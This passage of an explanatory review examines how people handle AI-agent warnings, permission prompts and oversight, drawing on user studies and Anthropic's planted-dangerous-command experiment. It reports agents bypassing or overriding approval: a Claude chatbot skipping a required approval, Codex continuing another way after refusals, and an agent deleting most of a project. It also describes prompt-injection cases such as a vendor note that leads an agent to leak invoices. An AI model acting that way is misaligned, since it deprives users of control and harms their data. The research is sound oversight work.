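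Li's participants also had nothing of their own to lose. In one of the older browser experiments, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, and something similar may have happened here. People might watch an agent more closely if it were spending their own money. But Li's participants were sitting in front of the agent while it worked, which the owner of an always-on agent usually isn't. They also only had to notice a problem. Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions test more directly whether they would stop one.

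#### Who noticed, and who felt safer

Participants' descriptions of their own habits poorly predicted whether they would notice an attack. Before the tasks, 76% said they often or always double-checked AI output. These participants noticed 8.3% of attacks, and the others noticed 8.2%. In another comparison, people who noticed an attack had rated themselves slightly more vigilant, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Confidence in spotting AI errors made no measurable difference to whether participants noticed attacks.

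Trust during the task seemed to matter much more. Those who had little trust in the agent's output noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. But participants reported their trust after the task, so some may have lost trust because they had spotted something wrong.

Some warnings made people feel safer without making them more alert. Participants who missed the attacks despite reminders or alerts often said they trusted AI more. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Lain and colleagues suspected the same reaction to the training page in their phishing trial. People who got alerts rated the experience as the most pleasant, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that users welcome a useful interruption, but the highest ratings came from those who had missed the attacks.

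Technical knowledge gave no visible protection. IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other people under each of the three warnings, and none of them noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues think experts judge the quality of an agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound. That may be right, but the gaps are small and one group had only 21 professionals. Li and colleagues also assigned people with relevant backgrounds to the coding and medical tasks, so the professionals may have faced harder attacks.

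Akhawe and Felt had found something similar in browsers. Linux users, whom they took to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 9%, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, which Linux users clicked through less often than Windows users.

Li and colleagues are more hopeful about letting people experience a simulated attack. Of those who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts, more than 90% said they would be more careful in future. But they were a minority of participants, they said this at the end of the session, and nobody checked what they did later. In the same experiment, people who said they habitually double-checked things noticed no more than those who didn't. In the phishing trials, which followed employees over time, falling for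 a fake email and then seeing a lesson did little, if anything, to make them more careful.

#### Warning or blocking

Software that can flag a suspicious output could also block it. A company has a good reason to warn instead of blocking when its software often raises false alarms, because blocking would then stop many legitimate tasks. But frequent false alarms also teach people to dismiss the warnings. Warnings are therefore likely to work worst where a company is most tempted to rely on them.

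Software is sometimes accurate enough for people to take its warnings seriously, but not accurate enough to act without asking them. Google's list of dangerous sites was accurate enough that people paid attention to the warnings, but browsers still let users continue because the list was occasionally wrong. Chrome gave users no way past some certificate errors on sensitive sites such as PayPal. These errors made up a fifth of its certificate warnings in 2013, and browsers have since moved further towards secure connections by default.

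### The disclaimer on the box

A notice at the start was the weakest of the three warnings in Li's experiment. Such a notice was also a large part of the warning Windows users got in late 2025, when Microsoft began testing agents such as Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes the company's original advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications".

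Microsoft disclosed in *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) that prompt injection through a document or an app could cause an agent to leak data or install malware. Windows also shows a warning that people have to acknowledge when they turn the features on. It's FOSS, in *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*, criticized Microsoft for shipping the feature despite knowing the risks.

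Microsoft considers the notice one of several protections. The features were in preview and are off by default, and only an administrator can switch them on. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate account for the agent and a contained workspace where the user can watch it and take over. At first, switching the features on let agents read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. In December 2025, Microsoft added a request for consent before an agent opens those folders. It also softened its advice, and now recommends reading the page and understanding the implications of enabling an agent.

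Having the feature off by default probably protects more people than the wording of the warning does, since someone who never finds the setting has no agent for an attacker to hijack. The people who see the warning have already gone looking for the feature and want to use it. Once an administrator turns it on, it is on for everyone who uses that computer, including family members who may never have seen the warning.

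A disclaimer can still help users decide what to authorise. Someone who learns that a document could make an agent install malware may leave the feature off, or try it only on a computer with nothing private on it. But a disclaimer is almost useless for detecting an attack. The user reads it once at most, and the attack may come months later in a file that looks normal even to someone who understands the risk, because the instructions are hidden.

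## What do people do with permission prompts?

A permission prompt is harder to ignore than a warning because the agent waits for an answer, but people also have more to lose by refusing it. Someone who turns back from a browser warning usually loses little, while someone who refuses an agent's request may lose the task they gave it. If Muse had asked Matt Robb whether it could send the buyer his address, he might have lost the sale by saying no. So people have a reason to press yes every time, even though only an occasional request is dangerous.

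### Permission requests on phones

Phones had permission prompts long before AI agents existed. Just before installation, early versions of Android listed everything an app could use, such as the contacts or the microphone. People could accept the whole list or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them install apps. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions. Among the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed.

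The survey also asked each person what three of the permissions allowed, and 3% answered all three questions correctly. The test was hard enough that the researchers had to correct one of their own answers when they discovered that any app could view or edit the phone's photos without permission. But a fifth of the laboratory participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues thought these people might protect others by writing about permissions in app reviews, much as employees protect their coworkers by reporting a phishing email.

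From version 6.0, Android showed a prompt when an app first needed a permission, and people could refuse that permission and keep the app. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people on their own phones for six weeks and found that they refused 16% of requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days and found that they refused 16.7% of about 36,000 requests.

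People took some care in choosing which requests to refuse. In the larger study, they refused 30% of microphone requests and 12% of storage requests. They refused 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they expected. Their most common reasons for refusing were that they could change their minds later, that they didn't use the feature, and that the app shouldn't need the permission. Each person had only about 21 decisions to make in a month.

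Neither study could show whether people decided correctly. A quarter of the approvals in Cao and colleagues' study came from people who thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. People refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4% of those that didn't, but the researchers cite earlier work in which many such explanations were wrong. An explanation may therefore make people more likely to approve a request without helping them judge it. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on interviews and large surveys, found that several misunderstandings about permissions were still common under the newer system.

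An approval on first use also tends to become a standing permission. Bonné and colleagues describe an experiment from before Android's change, *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), in which researchers recorded when apps used protected data on 36 people's phones. When the participants saw these occasions at the end of a week, they said they would have blocked a third of them. Asking at run time helps but doesn't remove the problem. In 24% of the approvals that Cao and colleagues asked about, people would have preferred to give permission only temporarily.

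People may also feel differently about a permission once they see what it means in practice, as Robb did with "replies". Bonné's participants were comfortable with 90% of their approvals right after giving them. At the end of the study, the researchers described specific kinds of access, such as an app seeing the pictures on the person's phone, without mentioning that the app already had it. People were not at all comfortable with 29% of these. Some of the permissions dated from before the study, so the two figures don't cover the same decisions.

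### How people answer coding agents

The best figures on agent prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it asked before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. The company says developers faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Cao's phone users faced fewer than one.

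According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. By a broader measure, 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

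Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are of all active users, almost half had in effect given up control over shell commands. Otherwise, about a quarter had.

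Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users escape approval fatigue. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to set up and maintain, or they can start it with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Anyone who types that option has seen the warning in its name. Some of them may be running the agent on a machine with nothing valuable on it, where skipping the prompts is reasonable. Anthropic's figure of 25% doesn't separate these people from those who are tired of being asked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

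Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, suggests why. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Reviewing a plan lets people decide what to do, whereas command prompts are about how to do it, which they mostly leave to the agent. A plan also comes before the agent has done much, so changing it wastes little work.

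This is good evidence that people will put effort into authorisation when a question concerns their own aims. It's weaker evidence that they will detect problems, because a user may reject a plan only to have the agent use the other database.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

A user who reads every permission prompt carefully might still approve 97% of them, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, such as running a test or saving a file the user asked it to change. An approval rate that high therefore doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts.

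Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts and the user refuses 30. If five of the actions are harmful, the user may have refused all of them or none, so the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. If 100 are harmful, the user has caught at most 30. In general, if h is the share of prompts that concern harmful actions, someone who refuses 3% of prompts cannot have a catch rate above 0.03/h. The approval rate therefore proves that harmful actions are getting through only if h is more than 3%, and nobody has published that share.

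Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. It had a reason to stress the weakness of prompts, because it published the figures when announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default. The rate excludes commands that ran without a prompt because of a standing permission. If users have already exempted the most routine commands, the remaining prompts should be somewhat more worth reading, which makes the high approval rate a little more worrying.

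*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic. If the company counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have grown more tired of the prompts, or the agent may have started proposing fewer things worth refusing.

To find out whether people would stop a harmful action, researchers have to show them one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve actions one by one allowed 40.3% of those that overreached. Anthropic ran a larger experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid testers.

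#### Developers and everyone else

Claude Code's users are mostly developers. Software-related jobs were the largest group in sessions where Anthropic could infer the user's occupation, and writing, fixing or testing code made up 56% of all sessions. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were management, sales and legal jobs. None of these groups is typical of consumers who ask an agent to sell a keyboard.

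It's hard to know whether consumers would review prompts more or less carefully than developers do. Developers can read a shell command, and many keep earlier versions of their files, so approving freely is less risky for them. They also see far more prompts than most consumers would. A consumer agent's request to send an email or buy a toaster is easier to understand than a line of code. But a sent email can't be taken back, and consumers may know much less about how an agent can go wrong.

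### Why people approve without reading

Accident reports give some idea of what happens when people stop checking. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which AI agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Most of the agents were coding agents. The researchers judged that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but the prompt didn't tell the user what they needed to know. Six reports involved both.

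One of the uninformative prompts came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a small script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any text file. A user in a hurry might well choose that option, since the task was harmless.

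Shorter prompts can be just as uninformative. "python3 setup.py" is a routine command for installing software, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever is in setup.py. A developer would have to read the file to know what they were agreeing to. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

Users' reports can't show how often prompts work, because people rarely complain publicly about an accident that a prompt prevented. Prompts might not have helped the 80 users who had let the agent act without asking, since they might have pressed yes anyway. The reports are better evidence of how users come to turn protections off. In one, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear up some duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project. In others, a sandbox blocked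 legitimate work so often, and the agent asked so often to run commands outside it, that users turned the sandbox off.

Carelessness did harm even to people who work with computers for a living. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened afterwards, users could recover easily in 31% and only with substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, at least some of the loss was permanent.

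#### What practitioners say they do

Salerno's team interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they decide on permission requests from coding agents. The team then surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, asked about working to a three-hour deadline, described reading nothing and testing the result afterwards.

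The practitioners checked some requests more closely than others. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read something than change it. These are sensible ways to save effort, and phone users treated unexpected requests similarly. But they fail when a harmful action looks routine, as in a prompt injection attack that uses a command the agent runs every day.

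Some of the practitioners' firmest limits would rule out a typical consumer agent. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% said the same of sensitive data. Muse's main selling points include sending email and booking travel. People who know these tools well may be refusing the access that companies now ask everyone else to grant, although developers also have less need for a coding agent to read their email.

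All of this is self-reported. Of the same respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, which seems inconsistent unless many people count a glance as close attention. Such self-descriptions were also unreliable in Li's experiment. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so their respondents may have had unusually strong views about permissions.

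Some people who barely read the prompts may be supervising the agent in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. In Salerno's survey, 69.2% said they sometimes interrupted or redirected an agent, and 52.3% checked its work at the end. A high approval rate is less alarming if the person is watching the screen. Consumers can't watch an agent that works while the app is closed, so a prompt on the phone may be the only supervision it gets.

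#### When a yes or a no means something else

Salerno and colleagues warn against letting an agent learn from its users' approvals, because people who press yes out of fatigue or haste haven't told anyone what they want. An agent could reasonably stop asking after someone has allowed the same kind of action 50 times, but if that person was approving without paying attention, the agent would have a standing permission they may never have meant to give. Users who approve without reading would also have the most influence on what the agent learns.

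Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. In 77 of Zhong's reports, the rules on an agent's file tools did not cover its shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with a file tool could still display its contents with a shell command. Someone who refuses a request to open a password file probably wants the agent to stay away from the passwords, but the software may apply the refusal only to one way of opening the file.

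### When do agents ask?

All this assumes that the agent asks for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They set permissions, gave the agents tasks and recorded when the agents asked for approval. Four of the five are aimed at least partly at people who don't write software.

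| Agent | When it asked | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that needed permission | Approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission prompts found | Set permissions for its remote browser |
| Claude chatbot | By default, but it sometimes approved its own actions | Stop this without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork | At least some of the time | Revoke access to a folder within the app |
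| Codex | By default, with optional automated review | Choose which tools the review covered |

The two versions of ChatGPT were at opposite extremes in asking for permission. Chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission. Agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed approval for the same action. OpenAI's help page lists confirmations before high-impact actions among the agent's safeguards, so agent mode may ask before more serious actions than the researchers tried. But a user who had learned from chat mode to expect a prompt would have had no warning that agent mode worked differently.

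The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The researchers found a technical record in their browser marking the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, and someone who asks for one has arguably approved it already. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" will assume that nothing has happened unless Claude has asked, and so may stop checking.

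Michael and Roesner could only observe the products from outside, and agents don't always behave the same way twice. The products have also changed since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Ordinary users should see fewer prompts as a result, and the automated reviewer's decisions matter more.

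Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer. The researchers found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had given it. New sessions started without the permission, but it still applied when someone reopened an old one. Users could withdraw it only by changing the operating system's settings, where these allowed it, or by uninstalling the app. Android users, by contrast, can withdraw permissions in the phone's settings menu. In Cao's study, people made 8% of their permission decisions there, and 40% of those took away a permission they had given earlier.

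## How often do people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it?

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment to plant a harmful action among an agent's permission prompts. People refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. In smaller studies, where people made fewer decisions or were told to look for mistakes, they caught roughly 40% to 75%. Research on older kinds of automation explains much of the difference.

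### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how designers who thought operators were unreliable had automated as much as they could of the work of running industrial plants and flying aircraft. They left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed, because they didn't know how to automate those tasks.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, thought it was close to impossible for people to watch an automated system for rare faults. Earlier experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to look for the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but this didn't work well because people can write down numbers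 without noticing what they are. Pressing "approve" takes even less thought than copying a number.

Bainbridge also noted that people can't follow each decision of a computer that decides better or faster than they do, so they can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. This applies when an agent compares 40 hotels in a minute, but not to everything agents do. Matt Robb, for example, could have told at a glance that the offer for his keyboard was too low. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", since a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Muse's failure wasn't obvious, because it stopped refreshing a ticket page and didn't mention it.

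Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it seems to be working. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the program missed. The program's reliability stayed the same for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose program was consistent were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

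When watching for malfunctions was their only task, though, people did it very well, and the program's reliability made no difference. So a person who only watches an agent might catch most of its errors. Few consumers will do that, because they hand over tasks in order to do something else.

The rarity of errors also matters. People searching pictures for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did.

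This effect is hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Becker and colleagues had more success with test pictures. In their study, 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in extra pictures that always contained a T and showed the students afterwards where it was. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. But when the students had two letters to look for, the test pictures helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often.

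Finding a letter is simpler than judging an agent's request, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a company could make users more alert by occasionally sending them a fake dangerous request, and that this would help mostly with attacks that resemble the fakes. Bainbridge also worried that remedies like this would make operators stop trusting a machine, because they would see it fail more often, even if the failures were artificial.

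### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

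Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well regardless of session length.

Approval fatigue may well explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why people approved 83% of the dangerous commands near the beginning. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving nearly everything when they used coding agents at work. Others may have read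 the command and not recognised the danger. Fewer prompts would help the first group and clearer prompts the second, but the published results don't separate them.

#### What the person added

A person who catches few dangerous commands could still be useful by catching the ones the program misses. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

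| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the reviewer and the person, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (one per session), or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%. Adding a person who answered every prompt would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, or one more dangerous command stopped for every 175 sessions.

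People were also worse than usual at catching what the automated reviewer missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses (13.6%), but they caught six (5%). The commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people as well, perhaps because they looked less dangerous. This weakens the case for keeping the user as a last layer of protection, because that layer is meant to catch what the others miss.

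The people in the table had to answer every prompt, though. If the reviewer handled routine actions and sent people only the doubtful ones, they would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that arrangement. The experiment also tested only whether people detected harmful actions, so the table leaves out refusals that depend on what the user wants.

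The catch rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often harmless commands were also refused, since a person or reviewer that refused everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused in this experiment, or how many the reviewer would have blocked. It reports elsewhere that people refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. The testers refused dangerous commands more than four times as often, so at least some of them were probably reading the prompts, although the two figures come from different people in different settings.

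### How far does the result carry?

The testers had nothing to lose, because no command ran and the files weren't theirs. They may also have assumed that a study wouldn't let them do any damage. Someone whose own photos or savings were at risk might well look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Some evidence suggests that higher stakes don't make people review requests as carefully as one would expect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed developers, most of whom said they were very or extremely worried about agents leaking personal data (68%) or running unsafe commands (62%). Those who knew of more incidents did not report reviewing requests more closely. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, developers in safety-critical settings reported approving actions without close review more often than other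 developers did. These habits were self-reported, and some of these developers may rely on other checks before anything reaches a customer. Even so, 61% of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They seem to have seen approval prompts as interruptions to their work on the code.

The testers weren't typical consumers either. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, and its chart caption, which Willison reproduces, calls them developers. They probably knew more about shell commands than the average person, but the approval prompts consumers see are usually easier to read, so consumers might catch harmful actions more or less often than the testers did.

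Real attacks would often be harder to spot than Anthropic's commands, which the company describes as clearly dangerous. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell an agent to download some model files before running a test. The download program is malicious, but the command looks like ordinary preparation. He couldn't see how any version of the automated reviewer would stop this, and a person approving the command would have no more information than the reviewer.

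The same difficulty comes up outside programming. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable, so even an attentive user would probably approve. To notice the problem, they would have to know what had gone into the file several steps earlier.

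Anthropic also gains from the result, since it sells agents that can work for hours. It says its business customers who use automated review produce about 25% more code changes. It has published the counts but not the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or how many different commands there were. If there were only a handful, one badly worded command could have changed the total a lot.

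These are reasons to doubt the exact figure more than the finding that people catch fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer. Even if people's true catch rate were three times as high, they would still have caught less than half as many as the reviewer did. Willison, who is generally sceptical of Anthropic's security claims, accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval. His doubts were about the 11% of dangerous commands that got through and the company's claims about prompt injection.

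Despite a catch rate of 13.6%, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. This advice makes more sense if people do better when they set aside time to examine one important change than when they answer a prompt in the middle of other work. Several smaller studies allow a rough test of that.

### When people know they should be checking

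Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, after two for practice. Half of the 12 were harmful. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people to each:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
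| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined result stated in a sentence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Even with the barest prompt, the catch rate was more than three times as high as in Anthropic's experiment, although many of the harmful requests were less obvious. The volunteers had only a few decisions to make and no other task. They would also have discovered quickly that bad requests were common. More information helped a good deal, though the groups were too small to show whether the last version was really better than the log. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of the two.

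People wouldn't sustain these rates in ordinary use. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and its user responds as the volunteers did to the best prompt. The user would stop about four of the five harmful requests, but would also refuse 141 harmless ones and spend roughly nine hours responding to all 1,000. Faced with that workload, people would start approving more readily, and more harmful requests would get through. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about their own study and expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare.

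#### Looks fine to me

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people checking an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code had a visible defect, with a failed automatic check and a comment that pointed to the problem. In the last two, the defect was silent, meaning the code broke one of the requirements but passed the check. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it guaranteed nothing more.

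People readily noticed the visible defects but found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the code they got wrong as about the code they got right, so a company couldn't find the risky approvals by asking users how sure they were. Eye movements and heart measurements weren't reliable signs of a missed defect either. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

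Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required check. But in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases across all the tasks, people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't realise what it meant.

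People therefore needed some idea of what might be wrong in order to check. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Similarly, "Are You Sure?" found that people who knew more about technology were no better at noticing that an attacker had turned their agent against them. Knowing how to program helps people find mistakes in a program, but apparently it doesn't make them more suspicious in general.

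Feedback may have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the gain could be from practice. Alertness may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so this is just a lead for further research. If it holds up, people supervising a good agent would probably struggle to catch its failures, because it would do far more than one task correctly between them.

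The test conditions also favoured the checker much more than everyday use would. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and people could take as long as they liked. People who miss most silent defects under those conditions are unlikely to find them in the few seconds they usually give a permission prompt. But the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so a different set of tasks would change the overall rate.

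#### Checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* reports on people who checked Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, on tasks closer to what a consumer might want. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

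In a second study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether finished answers were correct. They caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But many participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's steps looked reasonable, which suggests that the display mattered too. Bainbridge had expected a similar problem for plant operators, who could judge only whether a computer's decision seemed acceptable.

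Participants spent about five to nine minutes on each wrong answer, thinking aloud as they went. Consumers could do many errands themselves in that time.

### Watching an agent shop

Oversight did improve results in one study of consumer tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites in the style of well-known shopping, social media and video services. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into doing something against their interests. One site had a box already ticked to share the customer's information, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. The 22 participants did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

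Participants were less likely to fall for the trick when overseeing Operator than when acting alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally likely in four and more likely in two. (Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, apparently counting the ties.) On average, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when acting alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The largest gain was with the ticked box, where the share of people who avoided it rose from 33% to 80%.

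Much of this result is due to the agent. Earlier in the study, Operator had worked through the same 16 websites without a supervisor, avoiding 11 of the manipulations and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the better test of what a person contributes. People did better on them as supervisors, avoiding an average of 54% compared with 33% without an agent, but they still went wrong in nearly half of the cases where the agent asked them. Supervisors did worst on a site that falsely implied they had to register, which 25% of them avoided, compared with 40% of people without an agent. Each of these percentages comes from only about a dozen people.

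People mostly succeeded by being cautious. They often ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping past the terms and conditions, and this protected them from tricks they hadn't recognised. They said they hadn't noticed the manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at what the agent was looking at. One accepted its choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and saw that the bags might be a smaller size that they wouldn't have picked.

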